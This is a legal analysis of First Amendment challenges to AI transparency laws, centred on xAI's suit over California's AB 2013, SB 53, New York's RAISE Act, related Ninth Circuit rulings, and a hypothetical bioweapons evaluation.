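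The summaries that companies have posted are quite general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data that a model or other program generated), and gives a start date for collection of around 2018. xAI also posted a summary, which it describes as a limited disclosure made "as a precaution", and fears that California will find it insufficient. So the dispute is largely about how much more the state can demand.

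### Facts and judgments among the twelve topics

Disclosure laws are easier to defend when they require facts rather than judgments, as Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators. To see which AB 2013 requires, suppose a small company trains a chatbot on scraped web pages, a licensed newspaper archive and its users' conversations.

| Topic | What the company might report | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
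| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public websites, one newspaper publisher, its own users | Fact |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | The archive improves answers about recent history | Judgment |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | One to two billion documents | Fact |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, mostly in English | Fact |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Includes copyrighted text | Legal conclusion |
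| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Licensed the archive only | Fact |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes | Fact |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No | Fact |
| 9. Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Removed duplicates to save computing time, and hateful pages to keep answers civil | Fact about what, judgment about why |
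| 10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it still does | 2021 to the present | Fact |
| 11. When it first used the datasets | March 2025 | Fact |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes | Fact |

Nine of the topics are matters of fact, though some depend on a definition. For topic 3, the company counted documents, but it would have reported a far larger number if a "data point" meant a word. The term can be criticized as vague, but the number is still a fact rather than an opinion.

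Topic 5 calls for a legal conclusion, usually an easy one. Any company that has scraped a large part of the web can safely say that its data includes copyrighted text. The answer would be harder for a collection of old letters whose copyright status nobody knows. The company doesn't have to say whether using copyrighted text was lawful, which is the question that authors and publishers are litigating.

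The remaining two topics concern purposes. xAI concentrated on these in its appeal, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that there is no controversy about why developers clean data or what their systems are for. This is true of the duplicates but less true of the hateful pages, because somebody at the company decided which pages were hateful, and the company must now explain publicly why it removed them. Explaining the removal of politically sensitive material would be even more uncomfortable for a developer.

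A requirement like that starts to resemble the one in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit (2024) applied strict scrutiny to California's demand that social media companies report on content such as hate speech and disinformation. But the state chose those categories, whereas AB 2013 lets developers describe their data cleaning in their own words. The company in the example could probably comply by writing that it filtered pages "to improve quality". Such a vague answer is hardly a burden, but it is also of little use to readers, which weakens California's case for requiring it. If a judge found the two purpose requirements troubling, the sensible response would be to block only those.

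### xAI's complaint and motion

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the act took effect. It claims that the act is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", in words that Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted from the complaint, and that it therefore takes property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. That claim depends on how much detail California demands, and Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without apparent difficulty.

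xAI set out its speech claim more fully in its January 2026 motion for an injunction. It relied on *Hurley* for the idea that forced facts are forced speech. It then argued that forcing a company to speak always changes the content of what it says, so strict scrutiny applies. Its best authority was *Riley* (1988), about a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers disclose what share of the money they raised had actually gone to charity. That is as plain a fact as anything in AB 2013, and the Supreme Court still struck the requirement down. California can answer that the fundraisers were asking people to support causes, which is fully protected speech, while xAI would be describing a product.

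#### The one citation to *Sorrell*

xAI's motion cites *Sorrell* only once, to argue that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. It takes Kennedy's sentence that, given the legislature's "expressed statement of purpose", Vermont's law was plainly aimed at a particular viewpoint, and substitutes AB 2013 for Vermont's law. It omits *Sorrell*'s statement about information as speech.

The sentence doesn't fit AB 2013 very well, because Vermont's legislators wrote their dislike of drug marketing into the statute, while AB 2013 "lacks a statement of purpose", as xAI acknowledged a few pages earlier. The company relied instead on a Senate committee analysis, which said that disclosure would help "identify and mitigate biases". It argued that California was indirectly trying to change models' output by making developers name their sources.

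Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reads "bias" as a technical term, though it can also mean a political slant. A model that predicts traffic from weekday data alone will be wrong about weekends, and a medical model trained only on older patients may miss symptoms in younger ones. The committee also mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), privacy and copyright, which suggests that its concerns went beyond politics. A developer has to publish the same summary whether its chatbot is progressive or conservative, whereas Vermont's law left one side of an argument worse informed.

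xAI also objected to the exemptions, which in its view treat ideas about security and aviation as more deserving of secrecy than, say, ideas about creative writing. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, and he is right. Vermont's exceptions mattered because they let some people use the records to argue against the drug companies. Software that operates an aircraft isn't arguing with anybody.

The motion makes a stronger case that the act does not suit its purpose. xAI said people learn more from tests of a model's performance, which it already publishes, than from a list of what went into the model. It also questioned why developers must describe every model released since 2022, including some that few consumers still use. California would need a good answer to that question if a court asked whether the act requires more than necessary.

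### The March 2026 ruling

Judge Bernal denied the injunction on March 4. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, courts start with strict scrutiny when a state makes a company publish something, unless the required speech is commercial. Bernal concluded that the training data summaries are probably commercial, because they help people decide whether to use a model or trust its output. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether the developer had used certain medical data.

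He was not persuaded that the state was trying to influence xAI's outputs. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, he noted that the strongest language xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. He thought consumers were entitled to consider whether a model's data looked politically slanted to them, even though some might avoid the model as a result.

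#### Central Hudson over Zauderer

Bernal then had to choose between the two commercial speech tests. The lenient one comes from a case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Bernal said he might be inclined to find that AB 2013 met the conditions for Zauderer review. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, and he thought this case was even further from the original setting. He applied the Central Hudson test instead. (He also wrote that xAI had proposed Zauderer, which is odd, because its motion had asked for strict scrutiny.)

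This seems to be the most doubtful part of the ruling. In the phone radiation case, the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer even though the city wasn't correcting any deception, and trial judges in California must follow that court. Bernal's choice did have some support, because in 2025 the Ninth Circuit used intermediate scrutiny to uphold an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. xAI lost the motion, but California now had to show that a shorter list of topics wouldn't be enough.

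On the evidence so far, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. He added that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest, which is partly why he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He was also skeptical of its vagueness claim, since xAI had used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint. He thought more evidence might change the result, but that evidence will have to wait because he later paused the case in his court during the appeal.

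The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, which leave out most citations, do not discuss *Sorrell*, but they include a similar idea about listeners. Bernal supported the disclosure law by quoting an earlier statement that the First Amendment protects commercial speech partly because it "furthers the consumer's interest in the free flow of commercial information".

### The appeal

Three weeks after losing, xAI urged the U.S. Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision, on which Bernal had relied. The drug companies had asked for that review, and xAI supported them as a non-party in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). xAI argued that the Central Hudson test applies only to restrictions on commercial speech, and that a law that makes a company speak doesn't regulate commercial speech if the company isn't advertising anything. Otherwise, it said, a state could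 demand to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs.

That brief doesn't cite *Sorrell*, and its reasoning makes *Sorrell* less useful to a developer. If cases about restricting commercial speech can't supply the test for compelling it, neither can *Sorrell*, which was about a restriction. The brief is also hard to reconcile with xAI's argument in an earlier motion that courts generally treat compelling speech and restricting it alike. If they do, and restrictions on commercial speech get a more lenient test, compelled commercial speech should get a similar one. xAI can avoid this difficulty only by showing that the summaries aren't commercial speech, so the appeal depends heavily on how broadly the judges define that term.

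xAI filed its main brief in the Ninth Circuit in May and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes and answers its main arguments on this point:

- xAI said that the Supreme Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The full sentence says "usually defined".
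- xAI tried to distinguish the Oregon case because drug companies there report to a state agency and not directly to the public. But the agency then publishes what they report, apart from trade secrets.
- xAI said that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. Tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings either.

The last reply is convincing because a state rarely needs to compel a disclosure the seller wants to make. The second is less convincing because a company that reports to an agency isn't addressing its customers, and Bernal had to start from the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule for direct public disclosure.

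In its July brief, California told the court that the act served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state wants to keep its win under the Central Hudson test, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that it is also asking for the more lenient standard that Bernal declined to use.

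#### The outside briefs

In their brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups, including EPIC, compare a training data summary to an ingredient label. Parents may want to know whether a developer used datasets known to contain images of child sexual abuse, and a financial adviser may need to know whether a model was trained on confidential market information. A high-level summary might not reveal either fact, so the examples support the act's general aim better than they support its twelve topics.

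The brief supporting disclosure cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* once, for a list in Breyer's dissent of cases that recognize privacy as an important state interest. It also cites a different *Sorrell* case, about mercury labels, as an example of courts upholding a disclosure law. Neither the brief nor xAI's motion relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* for its statement that information is speech.

The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also supports California. A page on its website, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), summarizes its argument that judges should be more lenient toward laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. It thinks people need this information as citizens as well as consumers, because AI systems now affect so much of what they read. In a press release, Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into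 How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its legal fellows said that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". This resembles the argument about informed listeners that a state could draw from *Sorrell*. But the mention of citizens may carry some risk for California, because a training data summary looks less like ordinary commercial speech the more it matters to public debate.

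#### The November argument

According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the November 18 argument where the state's power to demand information ends. The question was fair, because the act's twelve topics are only a minimum. It also resembles xAI's point about Birkin bags.

California could offer some reasonable limits. It could say that a required disclosure must describe the product itself, which would rule out the bankers' hours and probably the handbag waiting list. It could also say that the disclosure must be factual, a requirement most of the twelve topics would meet. Neither limit would protect the recipe for Coca-Cola, another of xAI's examples, so California would also need to rely on the rule that a disclosure can't be unduly burdensome. The state insists that a general description is enough, which helps it here, but only if it doesn't later demand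 much more from xAI.

The court had not published a decision by November 28. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". If the judges apply strict scrutiny, xAI will very likely get its injunction. If they agree with Bernal about the Central Hudson test, the case will probably go back to him for evidence about how consumers use the summaries. If they choose Zauderer, California should win easily on the nine factual topics, and the parties would still dispute the two purpose requirements and how long a high-level summary must be.

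## Duties to test models and to record and report the results

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on tests of models, which xAI considers more informative than lists of training data. Both laws require large developers to explain how they check their most powerful models for the worst dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what they find. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

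### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training such a model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

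The act is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form doesn't count.

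A large developer has five main duties:

- It must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer reviews it every year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.
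- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers have this duty too.
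- It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

California's act doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what results are too dangerous. A developer describes its own approach and must then follow it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied against it. The weaker law is easier to defend in one way, because California dictates little of what a developer must say. But a law that mostly requires companies to write things is hard to describe as a regulation of conduct that affects speech only incidentally.

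SB 53 also restricts speech directly. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A state can ban misleading sales claims, but it has less power over a chief executive's essay calling fears about bioweapons exaggerated, because the essay is part of public debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court protected even a man's lie about winning a military medal. The good-faith exception should prevent most of these constitutional problems.

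### New York's amended act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments brought the act much closer to California's.

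| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes, reviewed at least yearly | Yes, reviewed at least yearly |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside audits | No | No |
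| Officials in charge | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general |

The revenue figure for New York comes from Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the description of the state's new office comes from Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act exempts academic research and, unlike earlier drafts, does not protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does protect them.

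As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged either law under the First Amendment. This may be because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature noted in its findings. A company that sues will probably start with three recent Ninth Circuit rulings, which don't bind judges in New York but would be hard for them to ignore.

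### Reports that make a company take a position

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they handled hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Each company had to say whether and how it defined these categories and give figures on the posts it had flagged. X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued.

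In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports probably weren't commercial speech. The judges thought a company describing its policies in the state's categories had to take a position on controversial questions, such as what counts as hate speech. They applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X. They suggested that California could have made companies disclose whether they moderated certain categories of content without making them define those categories. The state agreed in 2025 not to enforce the reporting provisions.

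An AI developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is also a category chosen by the state, and that reporting on it means accepting a disputed premise about how dangerous AI is. This objection has some force, since many people think the danger is exaggerated. But deaths from a biological weapon are much easier to define than extremism, and almost nobody thinks they are acceptable. SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds, so it seems closer to the milder law the judges had in mind than to the one they blocked.

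In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered the risk reports required by California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether its design could harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce the risks. The attorney general could demand a copy. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court said this didn't explain why the First Amendment would not apply to the duty to create them. It applied strict scrutiny and kept the reporting requirement blocked.

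Defenders of AI laws will quote the judges' remark that requiring businesses to measure certain types of risk from their services and disclose them to the government might not be a problem. California's law was different because the risk it addressed was that children would see speech the state disfavored.

A report on biological weapons falls between these two kinds. The model gives its help in words, so a developer can argue that the state is again making developers assess the dangers of speech. But the state is worried about an attack on other people, not about how the answer affects the reader. SB 53's exclusion of information available elsewhere also helps the state, because it focuses the developer on what the model adds.

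A duty to report cyber risk is easier for the state to defend when the model itself does the hacking. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its computers, the harm occurs without anyone reading or believing anything, so a report on that danger describes what a machine can do. But a report on how well a model teaches hacking would raise the same question as the bioweapons report.

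### The climate disclosure ruling

The third ruling is about two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 covers roughly 1,971 companies and SB 261 roughly 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

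SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes". For a chain of bakeries, Scope 1 would include the gas burned in its own ovens, and Scope 2 the emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from sources the company doesn't control, such as the farms that grow its wheat.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. Their *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that the laws compelled noncommercial speech and that SB 253's disclosures weren't about a product or service on offer. An opposing brief in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* (2025) argued that SB 261 required only factual information and satisfied Zauderer. At oral argument on January 9, 2026, the judges tried to distinguish standardized data from what FBT Gibbons's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* called "judgment-driven narrative".

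They decided on November 9, 2026 that the Scope 1 and 2 reports could go ahead, but that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated the Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets". No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The reporting requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The majority didn't decide whether the Zauderer test, which is easier for the state to meet, applied.

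The majority held that the Scope 3 reports were not commercial speech, because they were mostly about other people's conduct, and applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement.

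SB 261 had a different problem because it would require a company describing its climate risks to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect its plans. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that all three judges thought this law would probably fail because it demanded "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject. Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked both laws entirely.

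#### What the ruling means for AI reports

An SB 53 report can resemble all three kinds of climate disclosure. A test score is a fact about a company's own product, which makes it at least as commercial as a Scope 1 figure. A statement that the model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe is a prediction about a disputed subject, like those in an SB 261 report. The danger also depends on what users do with the model, so a developer could compare the report to a Scope 3 disclosure.

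That last comparison is the weakest. A bakery may not know how much diesel a farmer uses, but a developer can test its own model, and what the model can do doesn't depend on who is using it. The comparison with SB 261 is stronger, because the result of a capability test reveals little about danger until somebody interprets it. California could answer that SB 53 makes a developer publish the method it uses and the results it got, whereas SB 261 made companies discuss the future within the state's framework. The distinction is fair, but SB 53's ten required topics are also a framework written by the state.

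The two states may also have trouble showing that less intrusive measures wouldn't work. The judges in the climate case thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead of passing SB 261. A challenger would say the same about SB 53, since leading AI developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature tried to answer this argument in advance by finding that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. That finding will be more useful if the state can give specific examples.

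The states also have nothing comparable to the emissions studies, because nobody can easily measure how many catastrophes a reporting law has prevented. The states could cite *TikTok* to support relying on reasonable predictions of harm, but that was a national security case. A state would do better to ask a court to judge the law by whether it gives officials and customers accurate information, because that is easier to prove.

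The climate ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction. The trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 provision, and WilmerHale expected a request for rehearing. Unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court changes it, the ruling binds other Ninth Circuit panels, including the one considering xAI's appeal over AB 2013.

### Colorado and the breadth of xAI's objection

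xAI made a broader objection to Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Besides the duty of care, the act required developers of high-risk systems to give their business customers documentation on each system's intended uses, known limitations, training data and testing for discrimination. They also had to publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they learned that a system had probably caused it.

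xAI complained that these duties forced it to "create, maintain, and disseminate information". The phrase is very close to the information-as-speech statement, with "maintain" added. The reasoning is straightforward. If the government can't freely stop people from creating and sharing information, then it can't freely make them do so either.

The usual reply is that the same logic would invalidate ordinary safety recordkeeping and reporting rules. Employers must log serious workplace injuries and keep the logs for five years. Manufacturers must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn of a dangerous defect, and drug companies must submit clinical trial results before they can sell a drug. All of them must create, maintain and disseminate information. A judge would be very reluctant to accept a theory that put all these duties in doubt, a result Breyer worried about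 in his *Sorrell* dissent.

The reply is strong, but it only defeats the broad version of xAI's objection. A court could say that the First Amendment covers an injury log and still uphold the requirement easily. An injury log is also mostly factual, while a developer that explains how it manages the risk of discrimination has to say something about what discrimination is. xAI would have had a better argument if it had concentrated on that difference, which is the one that mattered in *X Corp.*

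SB 53's records also differ from many other safety records, which help officials enforce a separate rule about the product, such as the requirement that a drug be safe and effective. Colorado's documentation served its duty of care. SB 53 has no such general duty, so its records mainly help the state check whether a developer followed its own framework and described it honestly. Those purposes are legitimate, but a challenger can say that the state is regulating paperwork for its own sake.

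### One bioweapons evaluation in five stages

Suppose a large developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 biology graduates and asks each to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. It lets half of them use the model. Of those 30, 21 write a workable plan, compared with 9 of the 30 who work without the model. The developer must then decide whether the difference is large enough to cross a threshold in its safety framework.

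#### Running the test

*Sorrell* gives a developer very little help against a duty to test. The Court's statement that creating information is speech covers testing if read literally. But Vermont was keeping information from drug companies, whereas a duty to test makes the developer obtain information. The right not to speak protects people from having to say things, and it has never included a right to remain ignorant of what one's own product does.

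Philadelphia's ban on relying on an applicant's past salary is probably the nearest precedent, because it also regulated what a company does. The developer might cite *Chiles*, the talk therapy case, and point out that the graduates and the model communicate entirely in words. The state could answer that the duty applies whatever they say to each other, and that any sound method of measuring the danger would satisfy it. A court would most likely apply rational-basis review, and the duty would survive.

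The answer could change if the state required developers to test models for an opinion it disfavors. A duty to measure how often a model criticizes vaccines, and then to make it do so less often, would raise the same problem as the reports about children at issue in *NetChoice*.

#### Recording the result

If the developer must record its test results, such as that 21 of 30 succeeded, it has a real argument that the First Amendment covers the duty. The Tenth Circuit held that people who took notes on Wyoming's wildlife were creating speech. If that is right, a state that forces someone to take notes is compelling speech. This is a challenger's best use of the word "creation" in *Sorrell*'s statement that the creation and dissemination of information are speech. *NetChoice* supports the argument, because the Ninth Circuit objected to the duty to create the reports as well as the duty to hand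 them over.

Even if the First Amendment covers test records, it would give the developer little protection. Logging test results doesn't require the developer to take a side in any debate, and nobody outside the company has to see the log. A court might treat the duty as an incidental burden on speech, like a duty to keep an injury log, and apply rational-basis review. It might instead apply intermediate scrutiny, but the state should win under either standard because officials can't check a developer's claims without records. Strict scrutiny seems likely only if the law dictates conclusions that the developer must write down.

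SB 53 imposes fairly light duties at this stage. It requires developers to keep for five years the information they redact from published documents, but not all their notes from experiments. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule in June 2025 that would have made developers keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. That rule would probably have been constitutional too, and the burden of keeping so much detail would have been a stronger objection to it than the First Amendment.

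#### Filing it confidentially

If a developer's own scientists are already using the model, the developer must include a summary of its assessment in its next confidential filing to the Office of Emergency Services. This requirement compels speech to the government. *Sorrell* supports First Amendment coverage because the developer is conveying facts to someone else, but it doesn't indicate how strictly courts should review the requirement.

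*NetChoice* is the closest precedent a challenger could cite. It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially report their major donors. The concern there was that donors might stop giving if they feared exposure, a danger that hardly exists when a developer reports a test score. The state would prefer to rely on *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let securities regulators demand a list of an investment manager's holdings and stressed that the agency was the only audience.

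Confidentiality helps the state show that the burden is small, but it also makes the filing harder to classify as commercial speech. No customer or investor will read the summary, and the model may not be for sale. Oregon's drug price reporting requirement received intermediate scrutiny, but Oregon publishes most of what the reports contain. Intermediate scrutiny still seems the most likely test for a factual summary. Emergency officials have an obvious reason to know about a biological threat before it materializes.

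A challenger would do better to attack the predictive part. A regular statement on the chance of a catastrophe sounds much like an SB 261 report. California can reply that the developer only has to summarize assessments it has already made. But SB 53 also requires the developer to explain in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, so it can't easily avoid making an assessment.

#### Publishing a summary

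SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the assessment and its results when releasing the model. The climate ruling is the nearest precedent. The finding that 21 graduates succeeded with the model and 9 without it resembles a Scope 1 figure, and a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny or Zauderer. The summary is fairly easy to call commercial, because a hospital or university choosing a model might well want to know the result.

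The duty to publish the developer's conclusion about catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the duty to publish the score. The developer could write that the result "did not reach the threshold in our framework", which is at least a fact about its own decision. But an SB 261 report would also have contained a company's own conclusions, and the judges still thought that law would probably fail strict scrutiny. If a court accepted the developer's challenge, it could block only the duty to publish the conclusion and leave the duty to publish the score in place.

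As with AB 2013, *Sorrell* supports First Amendment coverage at this stage but doesn't help a court choose a legal test. The power to redact matters more in practice, because it lets the developer publish the numbers without the laboratory procedure.

#### Being forbidden to publish

Now suppose a state barred the developer from telling anyone about the test. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does this, but a legislature might worry that the details would help an attacker. *Sorrell* supports the developer most strongly here, because the state would be keeping a willing speaker from sharing information with people who want it. The developer wouldn't need a broad reading of the information-as-speech statement, since the test report is plainly speech and the ban would restrict its dissemination.

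A ban on publishing evaluation results would very likely face strict scrutiny. It would apply to one subject, and if it bound only AI developers, it would single out speakers too. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (October 2026), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that stopped employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about politics or religion. The state described the law as a rule about how employers treat workers, but Judge Tallman held that it was content-based because it applied only when the employer had communicated its opinion on those subjects. Strict scrutiny would be easier to justify for a ban on publishing evaluation results, because publishing is the act that would violate it.

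*Bartnicki*, in which the Supreme Court protected the broadcast of a secretly recorded call, is the main precedent for publishing true information. The developer has a stronger position than the broadcaster did because it lawfully produced the information itself. If the state used a court order to block publication, it would also have to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints, which the federal government failed to do in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971.

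The state's closest precedent is probably *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though its author said he had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was valid. The state could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. But the ban covered only help given to or coordinated with those groups, so people could still publish independently.

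A ban on publishing might survive if it covered only the steps the model gave for producing a pathogen. Vermont feared that detailers would persuade doctors, whereas the fear here is that one reader in a million will follow the instructions and kill people. The government would have a stronger case if it had supplied some of the information in confidence for the test, because it could then cite *Seattle Times*, in which a newspaper had obtained information through a lawsuit.

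Courts would almost certainly strike down a ban on revealing that 21 graduates succeeded with the model's help. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from that number, but it could affect whether people buy the model or want the government to regulate it. The case against the ban would be even stronger if it let developers announce reassuring results but not alarming ones, because the state would then be tilting a public debate, as Vermont did.
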